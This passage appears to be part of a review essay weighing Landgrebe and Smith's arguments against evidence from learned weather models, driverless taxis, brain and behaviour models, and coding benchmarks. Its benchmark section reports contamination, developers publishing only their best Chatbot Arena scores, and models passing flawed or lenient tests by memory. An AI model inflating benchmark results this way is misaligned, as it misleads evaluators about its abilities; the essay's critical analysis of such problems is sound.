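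In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, which can be calculated from the masses and distances using Newton's law. Its answers were poor, and the formulas the researchers found to reproduce them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

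The experiment supports the objection to B1, since the network reproduced the orbits without the law that generates them. Johannes Kepler had likewise described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. The experiment also supports a doubt that Landgrebe and Smith share with many critics of machine learning, because the network's skill did not carry over to a closely related task. Sending a probe to Mars, for example, requires knowing forces as well as past orbits. One network's failure does not show that others must fail, but it does show that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a model will work on other tasks.

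Jonathan Richens and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about programs that act as well as predict. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), they proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a lever releases food 70% of the time. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for its next ten presses, "food at most r times" and "food more than r times". A competent agent picks the likelier one. With r = 6 it picks "more than 6", which has a probability of about 65%, and with r = 7 it picks "at most 7", at about 62%. The observer can infer from this switch that the chance of food is near 70%, even if nobody told the agent so and the number doesn't appear in its program. The model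 must be more accurate if the agent can achieve goals with more steps, but an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a model at all.

This theorem supports the authors' view that competent behaviour requires a model, at least of the environment. But nobody has to construct that model first, because an agent acquires it while learning to achieve its goals. A machine trained to forage as well as a parrot would contain a model of where food is found and how husks open, but it would not need a model of the parrot's brain. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and that the probabilities never change, so it cannot show that training would succeed in the world after the storm.

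## Weather forecasts and driverless cars in use

Trained programs are already used in settings that no short set of laws describes. Weather centres issue forecasts from neural networks every day, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. Landgrebe and Smith class both the atmosphere and traffic as complex systems, and they have said what they expect machines to fail at in each.

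Landgrebe and Smith regard a weather forecast as a partial emulation, and in their 2021 paper they write that forecasts are "never accurate over longer periods". In the same paper they describe a driverless car in downtown San Francisco or on the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe. They argue that a missile-defence program has an easier job because Newton's laws describe the incoming missile. The car may meet a flock of birds flying low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, or a confused pedestrian in fog that scatters the headlights. In their view, such events add variables that the training data lack, so nobody can collect adequate data. They also write that trained programs cannot cope with cases that are rare in or absent from the training data. In the book they go further and demand that driverless cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides.

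### How a learned weather model works

Every forecast begins with an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. A weather centre makes it by combining new observations with its own latest forecast. In a conventional, physics-based forecast, a supercomputer then solves the equations of air motion step by step. A learned model starts from the same analysis but uses a trained network instead of the equations.

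Developers usually train the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many programs use the years 1979 to 2017, on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. At each of these 1,038,240 points, the data give quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity, many of them at several heights. If x(t) is the list of all these values at time t, the network F with parameters θ computes

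x(t + 6 hours) = F_θ(x(t), x(t − 6 hours)).

Training adjusts θ until the output is as close as possible to the ERA5 data for six hours later. To forecast further ahead, the program uses its output as the next input, as the reservoir computer does. Hugging Face's *weathernext cyclones* page, which hosts a copy of Google DeepMind's hurricane program, describes six-hour steps of this kind, and a 15-day forecast takes 60 of them.

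The network is not given the equations of motion, but the data it uses were produced partly with physics-based models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that learned models mostly depend on ERA5 and on the analyses of a physics-based system, both for training and for their starting states. They are therefore a less pure example of learning without a model than the reservoir. Some programs now forecast directly from observations, but those with the strongest record so far still rely on physics-based analyses.

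The choice of loss function also matters. Many early programs minimised the squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be near 34°C or near 40°C, and the local record is 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is about 37°C, although that temperature may be less likely than either of the other two. Such a program would not forecast a record, even if it had correctly learned that the chance of one was 50%. Newer programs avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that covers the range of possibilities. About half of them would be near 40°C.

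### The operational record

Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) and GenCast (2025) showed that learned models could compete with physics-based ones. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Both comparisons used past weather. In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and other experimental models. By then it was using its own learned system daily.

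That system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), began issuing single forecasts in February 2025 and ensembles in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that, for most quantities, its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based system. For rain and snow, the improvement gives half a day to a day of extra warning. Work on physics-based models has gained about a day of warning per decade. AIFS cannot replace the physics-based system for every use, because AIFS works on a 31-kilometre grid and the older system on a 9-kilometre grid. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based system "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth.

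The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched a forecasting system based on GraphCast in December 2025 (Shi, 2026). NOAA's learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by about a day compared with its physics-based one, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* shows that a combination of the two does better than either alone. The physics-based model must therefore contain information that the learned one lacks.

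Hurricane forecasts also allow a comparison with human experts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's program predicted storm positions slightly better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts beat nearly all the other models. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by early September 2026, the program was predicting positions more accurately than the official forecasts and every other publicly available model, averaged over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

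The forecasters kept an advantage in the most extreme weather. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. Google DeepMind's program predicted its path better than any other model. But the forecasters, who could consult all the models, predicted its strength more accurately than any of them up to 96 hours ahead, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, they forecast that it would reach Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane, and it arrived as a Category 5.

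In August 2026 Google DeepMind published an account of its hurricane program in *Nature*. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the program's three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind structure were about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. Meteorologists had assumed that forecasting a storm's strength requires a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it occur near the storm's centre. The program uses a 28-kilometre grid, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls how it succeeds with such a coarse grid an open research question. The program predicts part of a complex system better than the explicit models do, but its developers cannot fully explain why.

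Landgrebe and Smith are still right that forecasts fail over longer periods. Learned forecasts of particular weather also fail after about two weeks, though a hurricane warning three days ahead is still useful. The record is harder to reconcile with their 2021 claim that data from complex systems are never representative enough to train on. They could reply that they have always accepted partial models, and in the same paper they say that AI can model partial aspects of such systems very successfully. But once partial models can be this good, an engineer can no longer judge whether a particular task is feasible just by knowing that the system is complex.

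### When the weather is unlike the past

A learned model can forecast well and still get the physics wrong. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting state of Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and measured how the forecasts diverged. In physics-based models, very small errors grow extremely fast at first, which led Lorenz to suggest an absolute limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this fast growth. Taken at face value, its behaviour would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the changes were as large as today's measurement errors, it behaved much like a physics-based model. The failure therefore did little harm to daily forecasts, but it made the model unreliable for studying the limits of prediction, which its developers had not trained it to do. Newer learned ensembles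 often represent uncertainty well, but they get much of their variety from random numbers, so this doesn't show that they reproduce the growth of tiny errors.

AIFS sometimes forecast rain at isolated points where none was due, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia. ECMWF traced the errors to a link the network had learned between soil moisture and rainfall that has no physical basis. The developers cut the weight of soil moisture in training by a factor of 100, and the false rain disappeared.

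The clearest case of distribution shift in service came in May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, including its treatment of sea ice and of the exchange between ocean and air. The upgrade changed the analyses from which AIFS starts, and tests beforehand showed that existing versions of AIFS did worse with the new analyses. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe retraining it with five months of trial data from the upgraded system. Adding these data to the older data worked better than finishing the training on the new data alone. The retrained version forecast better than the old one when both started from the new analyses. In parts of the Arctic, however, its errors in air temperature near the ground, measured against the analyses, were about 30% larger than before the upgrade.

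This supports Landgrebe and Smith's point about shifting data, since a modest change in the inputs harmed a leading system. It also shows that the harm can be limited. When scored against observations, the retrained ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the upgraded physics-based system. But people noticed and repaired the problem, which AIFS could not have done by itself.

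Sun and colleagues (2025) also created a shift on purpose by training a learned model, FourCastNet, on data from which they had removed strong tropical cyclones. Messori and colleagues report that the model then had difficulty predicting Category 5 storms, the strongest class. In an earlier experiment with Lorenz's equations, a network likewise did very poorly in any region that its developers had left out of the training data.

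Yet a global model can cope with weather that is new to one region if its training data include something similar from elsewhere. In April 2024 Dubai received about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for the region, and GraphCast and AIFS forecast the event up to eight days ahead. In a later paper, Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar events in other parts of the world that were included in training. The experiment with the missing cyclones suggests that a model may fail when it has been trained on nothing similar from anywhere.

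Records allow a broader test, because they are common in a warming climate. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a point on land was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring points in the same event. GraphCast and most of the other learned models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, over all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave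 as if each place had a soft upper limit.

Two studies in October 2026 changed the interpretation of this result. All the learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and most are designed to predict an average, like the 37°C in the example above. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, so it would predict either 34°C or 40°C. Over 100 such days with 50 records, HRES would typically forecast 50 records, with 25 correct and 25 false alarms. The average forecast would miss all 50 records but raise no false alarms. A score that counts only the days with records ignores the false alarms.

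Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found this pattern in forecasts for 2022. The learned models mostly missed records, while HRES forecast too many. HRES tended to win when only actual records were scored, and the learned models generally won on measures that also penalised false alarms. The difference came mainly from forecasts that were systematically too mild or too extreme, and much less from an inability to tell which days were dangerous. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by also scoring cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still won. The scoring therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it.

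*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. The paper tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. One of its measures, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% for a record that then occurs scores 0.09, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score for record heat was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, when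 London broke its record, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool even 12 hours ahead.

Newer models have therefore overturned the finding for heat, with some reservations. Wessel and colleagues examined only one year and one variable, and they scored the forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses. The results were mixed when they used ERA5 instead, which contains fewer than half of the heat records found in the analyses. The learned models also did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, although its probabilities remained less accurate. The records may also have resembled weather in the training data, because a record temperature in London may be normal for a summer day in Madrid.

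Developers have also improved forecasts of storm strength. In tests on the storms of 2025, AIFS underestimated wind speeds by almost 29 knots (54 kilometres an hour) on average. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, trained a second program on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's mistakes. Correcting for these cut the average underestimate on the 2025 storms to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened very rapidly, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23, which is still large. None of these improvements has been tested on a storm stronger than any in the historical record, so the result of the experiment with the missing cyclones still stands.

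### Driverless cars and human drivers

Unlike a weather model, which only forecasts, a driverless car has to act among people who react to it. Landgrebe and Smith count such a car as an agent in an open environment, unlike an airport train on its own track. Rapaport would compare driverless cars' serious accidents with those of human drivers instead of asking for proof, but allows that the cars might have kinds of accidents that people do not.

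The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles driven by the taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. For Waymo, they used the crashes that companies must report to the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, they used crash records from the same areas, adjusted for injuries not reported to the police and for the busier streets where the taxis tend to drive.

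The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash studied. The company was studying its own product, so the results deserve some caution, particularly the adjustments to the human figures, but errors in those adjustments would have to be very large to reverse the result.

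The study covers too few miles to measure how often the taxis kill people. About 1.3 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, one would expect about 0.7 deaths over the study's 56.7 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would show little. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, not motorways, in four cities where snow is rare or unknown. Waymo maps the streets in detail beforehand, and its staff can advise a car remotely when its software requests help.

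Some driverless cars have failed in the way Landgrebe and Smith predict. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across the lanes. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake within minutes of each other, but cars that run the same program share its flaws. Waymo then changed the software in all its cars to fix the problem.

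In a worse accident, in San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres. Most people would have realised that someone might be under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. This is the new type of accident that Rapaport had in mind. It also shows that the figures for one company's cars do not apply to another's.

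In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution in a single doubtful case, but it failed when hundreds of cases occurred together. The cars' good safety record is therefore partly due to the staff who support them.

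Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still fail every time they meet some rare situation. Suppose a situation arises once in 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have met it five or six times in the study, and if they had crashed every time, the overall rate would barely have changed. Landgrebe and Smith are right that no such statistic provides the assurance of a proof. By Rapaport's standard, however, Waymo's record counts against the 2021 claim that nobody can gather adequate training data for a car in San Francisco, unless "adequate" means that the data cover every situation the car could meet.

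The record is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. A person who drives a taxi can also notice that a passenger is ill, argue about the fare and learn another job. Waymo's program only drives, on streets the company has chosen and with help available. Landgrebe and Smith can accept all of its success as narrow AI.

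## Learned models of brains and human behaviour

Models of brains bear more directly on the book's main claim than weather forecasts and driverless cars do. Landgrebe and Smith write that the lack of models is "most striking in neuroscience". They point out that the standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, has almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages, and they do not expect this to change soon.

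In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that partial models are not enough, because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. They note that even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs the brain. This shows that many parts of the brain matter, but it does not show how much detail a model needs about each part. Researchers can investigate that by comparing simplified models of nervous systems with living animals.

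### A worm with about 300 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten cited the worm in support of the book, because even with this map nobody could model its behaviour.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to missing measurements. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another. Worms also rely heavily on neuropeptides, chemicals that carry signals outside the mapped connections. One team stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map would predict. By autumn 2025 nobody had recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once.

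Programs trained on such recordings can predict neural activity a short time ahead. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of neural network to predict each step from the ones before. The best networks predicted the worms' activity for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, doubling the training data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

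Another model, BAAIWorm (2024), links 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It crawls in a zigzag towards the source of an attractive chemical, as real worms do. Its developers checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against measurements, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings. Many different settings might produce the same crawl, so the similar movement is weak evidence that the model works as a worm does. BAAIWorm also doesn't reproduce real worms' ability to sleep, learn to avoid harmful smells or change their search pattern when food runs out.

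Almost 40 years after its wiring was mapped, the worm is still evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism. But some of the missing measurements are feasible. In 2023 researchers proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to work out how each one responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled a fruit fly's brain without training a network. They began with a map of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. They also used predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations, with voltages in millivolts and time in milliseconds:

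dv/dt = [g − (v + 52)]/20

dg/dt = −g/5.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades quickly. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. It then adds 0.275 to g in the receiving neuron for every synapse between them, or subtracts that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. A single signal through 100 synapses adds 27.5 to g, which raises the voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts. One such signal cannot make a resting neuron fire, but two arriving together can.

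The researchers adjusted only the figure of 0.275, choosing it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce a realistic response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube. That response therefore doesn't test the model. But the wiring clearly matters, because when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations.

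To test the model properly, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 controls. The model had predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Only 14 types triggered the movement, so always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%. That the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm is therefore more impressive than its overall accuracy.

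Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct, or 84% without this experiment. The model also made a new prediction, that a group of taste neurons which earlier work had linked to attraction to low levels of salt would suppress feeding. Activating these neurons in living flies reduced the response to weak sugar and, as the model had also predicted, did not block the response to strong sugar.

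The model's mistakes often involved things it left out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so it can't simulate what happens when one inhibitory neuron switches off another that is normally active. It also has no neuropeptides, and it wrongly predicted no effect on feeding from a cell type that seems to depend on them.

These results weaken the argument from intoxication. The model ignores the shapes of neurons and many of their chemical signals, yet it predicts several responses correctly. Living flies also tolerate the loss of some parts. Ten cell types can each trigger feeding movements, but experiments found only five that flies needed for their normal response to sugar. However, the tests covered only simple feeding and grooming responses, and the model does not include learning, hunger or control of a body. It falls far short of the standard in the authors' 2021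 paper, an insect that survives in changing surroundings.

### What a mouse sees

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, and no complete wiring map exists. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network on activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes what the animal sees. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched videos while standing or running on a treadmill. They trained a shared network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then, for each new mouse, kept the core fixed and trained only the parts specific to that animal.

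A neuron responds slightly differently each time a mouse watches the same video, so even a perfect model could not predict every response exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would achieve. For example, if half of the variation in a neuron's responses is noise, the highest possible correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. A measured correlation of 0.46 would then give a score of 0.46/0.71, or about 0.65.

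Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating a stimulus. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, they showed mice 500 test images ten times each and analysed only the 14,504 neurons, out of 29,608, that responded reliably. Scores from such a study apply to the more predictable half of the neurons and may overstate how well the model describes the whole region.

With less than 30 minutes of training video from each new mouse, Wang's models reached a median score above 0.65 on videos they had not seen. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of video. A score of 0.65 means the model explains about 42% (0.65²) of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

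The models also predicted responses to still images, moving dots, flashing spots and drifting stripes, although they were trained only on natural videos. After 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median score for drifting stripes was above 0.55. The models could also identify the angle of line a neuron responded to most, with a typical error of 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences.

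The new stimuli were a distribution shift in the brain's inputs, and the model performed reasonably well on them. But the shift was limited, because the images appeared on the same kind of screen and the mice did not have to act on them. The model also received measurements of each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed, so it didn't have to predict what the mouse would do.

A model of a young zebrafish was less successful. Its developers recorded about 70,000 neurons, most of the fish's brain, for two hours during nine tasks, and left one task out of the training data. The model generalised to that task better when predicting one second ahead than when predicting over longer periods. Training it first on data from two other fish did not help, whereas Wang's network benefited from data on other mice.

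### From parts of brains to whole brains

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once by autumn 2025. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. In people, surgeons can insert a probe that records up to about 100 individual neurons at a time, out of 86 billion. Light scatters in brain tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record a whole mammal's brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future.

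One proposal is to work out what most neurons do from their connections and molecules, after learning the relationship in small animals. Nobody yet knows how well this will work. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

These figures support Landgrebe and Smith more strongly than the difficulties with the worm do, because they show how far anyone is from having the data for a complete human model. They do not show that the data will always be unobtainable. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human brain emulation will eventually happen, though probably not for a few decades.

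Behavioural data are much easier to collect than neural data, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that they contain much less information. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might copy the writer's style convincingly but invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary does not mention. They would call such a program a simulation and reserve "emulation" for models that reproduce the causes inside the brain. Landgrebe and Smith use "emulation" more broadly, so their claim also covers programs that learn from behaviour alone.

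### Centaur

The most ambitious of these programs is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out the results of 160 psychology experiments as text. In these experiments, which included gambling, memory and learning tasks, more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues then trained an existing language model, Llama, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

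Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%.

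Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about flying carpets, added a third option to a type of task that always had two in training, and tried logical reasoning problems, which the training data did not include. In each case Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did. This is evidence against the idea that a learned model of behaviour must fail when the task changes, although all these tasks still offered a short list of possible answers.

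Critics doubt that Centaur works as a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to always give one particular answer. Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers instead of understanding the task. But a good predictor might do the same, because a person's earlier choices are strong evidence of their next one.

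Sabrina Namazova and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). Centaur is accurate when it can see a real person's previous choices. But when it has to act as the participant and continue from its own choices, as a machine meant to act like a person must, its behaviour departs systematically from people's. One of the reservoir computers trained on Lorenz's system failed in a similar way.

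### Predicting one person

Centaur learns what people in general tend to do. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to imitate particular individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

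The imitations matched about 69% of the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported a score of 85%.

A simple calculation shows why a person's consistency is the right ceiling for an imitation. Suppose someone is undecided about a question and says yes with probability p each time. The chance that two of this person's answers agree is

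p² + (1 − p)².

If p is 0.9, the answers agree 82% of the time. A perfect copy of this person, with the same 90% tendency to say yes, would also agree with the original 82% of the time. Requiring the imitation to match every answer would therefore hold it to a higher standard of agreement than the person's own answers meet.

The ceiling applies to imitation, but forecasts can exceed it. If a person answers yes with probability p = 0.9, always predicting yes would be right 90% of the time, although the person's own answers agree only 82% of the time. The ceiling also depends on the delay between the two surveys. People change their minds, so their answers would probably be less consistent after ten years than after two weeks.

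The score of 85% also needs a baseline, because many survey answers are easy to guess. Imitations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 71%, so the interview added about 14 percentage points. The imitations did less well on economic games, in which people decide how much money to share or risk. Their choices correlated with the participants' choices 66% as strongly as the participants' own two sets of choices correlated with each other.

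Park's results show that two hours of conversation contain enough regularity to predict many of a person's opinions without a model of that person's brain. But answering a survey is far easier than dealing with the situations of daily life. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith describe *One Boy's Day* (1951), in which psychologists took about 450 pages to record everything a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town did on 26 April 1949, and where he did it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a system emulating human mental activity would have to deal with all such settings as they keep changing.

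Neither Binz nor Park tested a program on anything like that day. It would also be hard to know what score to expect, because the boy could not relive the day to show how consistent he was. Researchers could instead compare a program's predictions with those of people who knew him well, such as his parents or his teacher.

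## Tests of AI on problems it has not seen

Park's imitations and Centaur had to predict what people would choose or say. Most tests of AI instead give a program tasks, such as repairing software or answering exam questions, and score the results. Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their 2026 paper to these tests, called benchmarks, because they think rising scores are their opponents' main remaining evidence.

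### The case against benchmarks

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes many test questions and their answers. A model trained on a test's questions can score well by remembering the answers, a problem called contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and had models guess it. Some commercial models succeeded, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in every setting.

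Developers can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. For example, if the scores of ten such versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 15 points above their true level. Other benchmarks use language models as judges, which tend to favour long answers and answers with citations, whether or not the answers are correct.

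Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They add that even a clean benchmark is a fixed sample of tasks, so a high score doesn't guarantee good performance when the distribution of tasks changes.

### Two coding benchmarks

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they reviewed.

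Landgrebe and Smith report this figure correctly, but it does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests can cause such failures. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. Most of the flaws also lower scores, and a good programmer would fail many of the affected problems too. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name not given in the problem description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

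Contamination instead raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, 6% of the set, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced the option the hidden tests required. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, and Google's did so when given only a problem's identification code. The audit therefore supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that the scores, which had reached 80.9%, are a poor measure of ability, but it does not show how much of the 80.9% came from memory.

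Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) presented a harder benchmark of 1,865 problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They published 731, withheld 858, and took the other 276 from private code bought from start-up companies. Landgrebe and Smith imply that leading models scored about 23% on the private code. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1% on the public problems. The best score on the private code was 17.8%, which supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument slightly better.

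But the best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the rise came from changes in how people ran the test, since GPT-5 itself later scored 41.8% under different settings. The best model on Scale Labs' own leaderboard scored 61.5%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. The Decoder reported that one task's description specified a single space, while its hidden test required two. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least roughly 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

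Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed test does not show that a model lacks an ability, and that such audits are not evidence that AGI is impossible. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist contamination.

### The prediction about renewed tests

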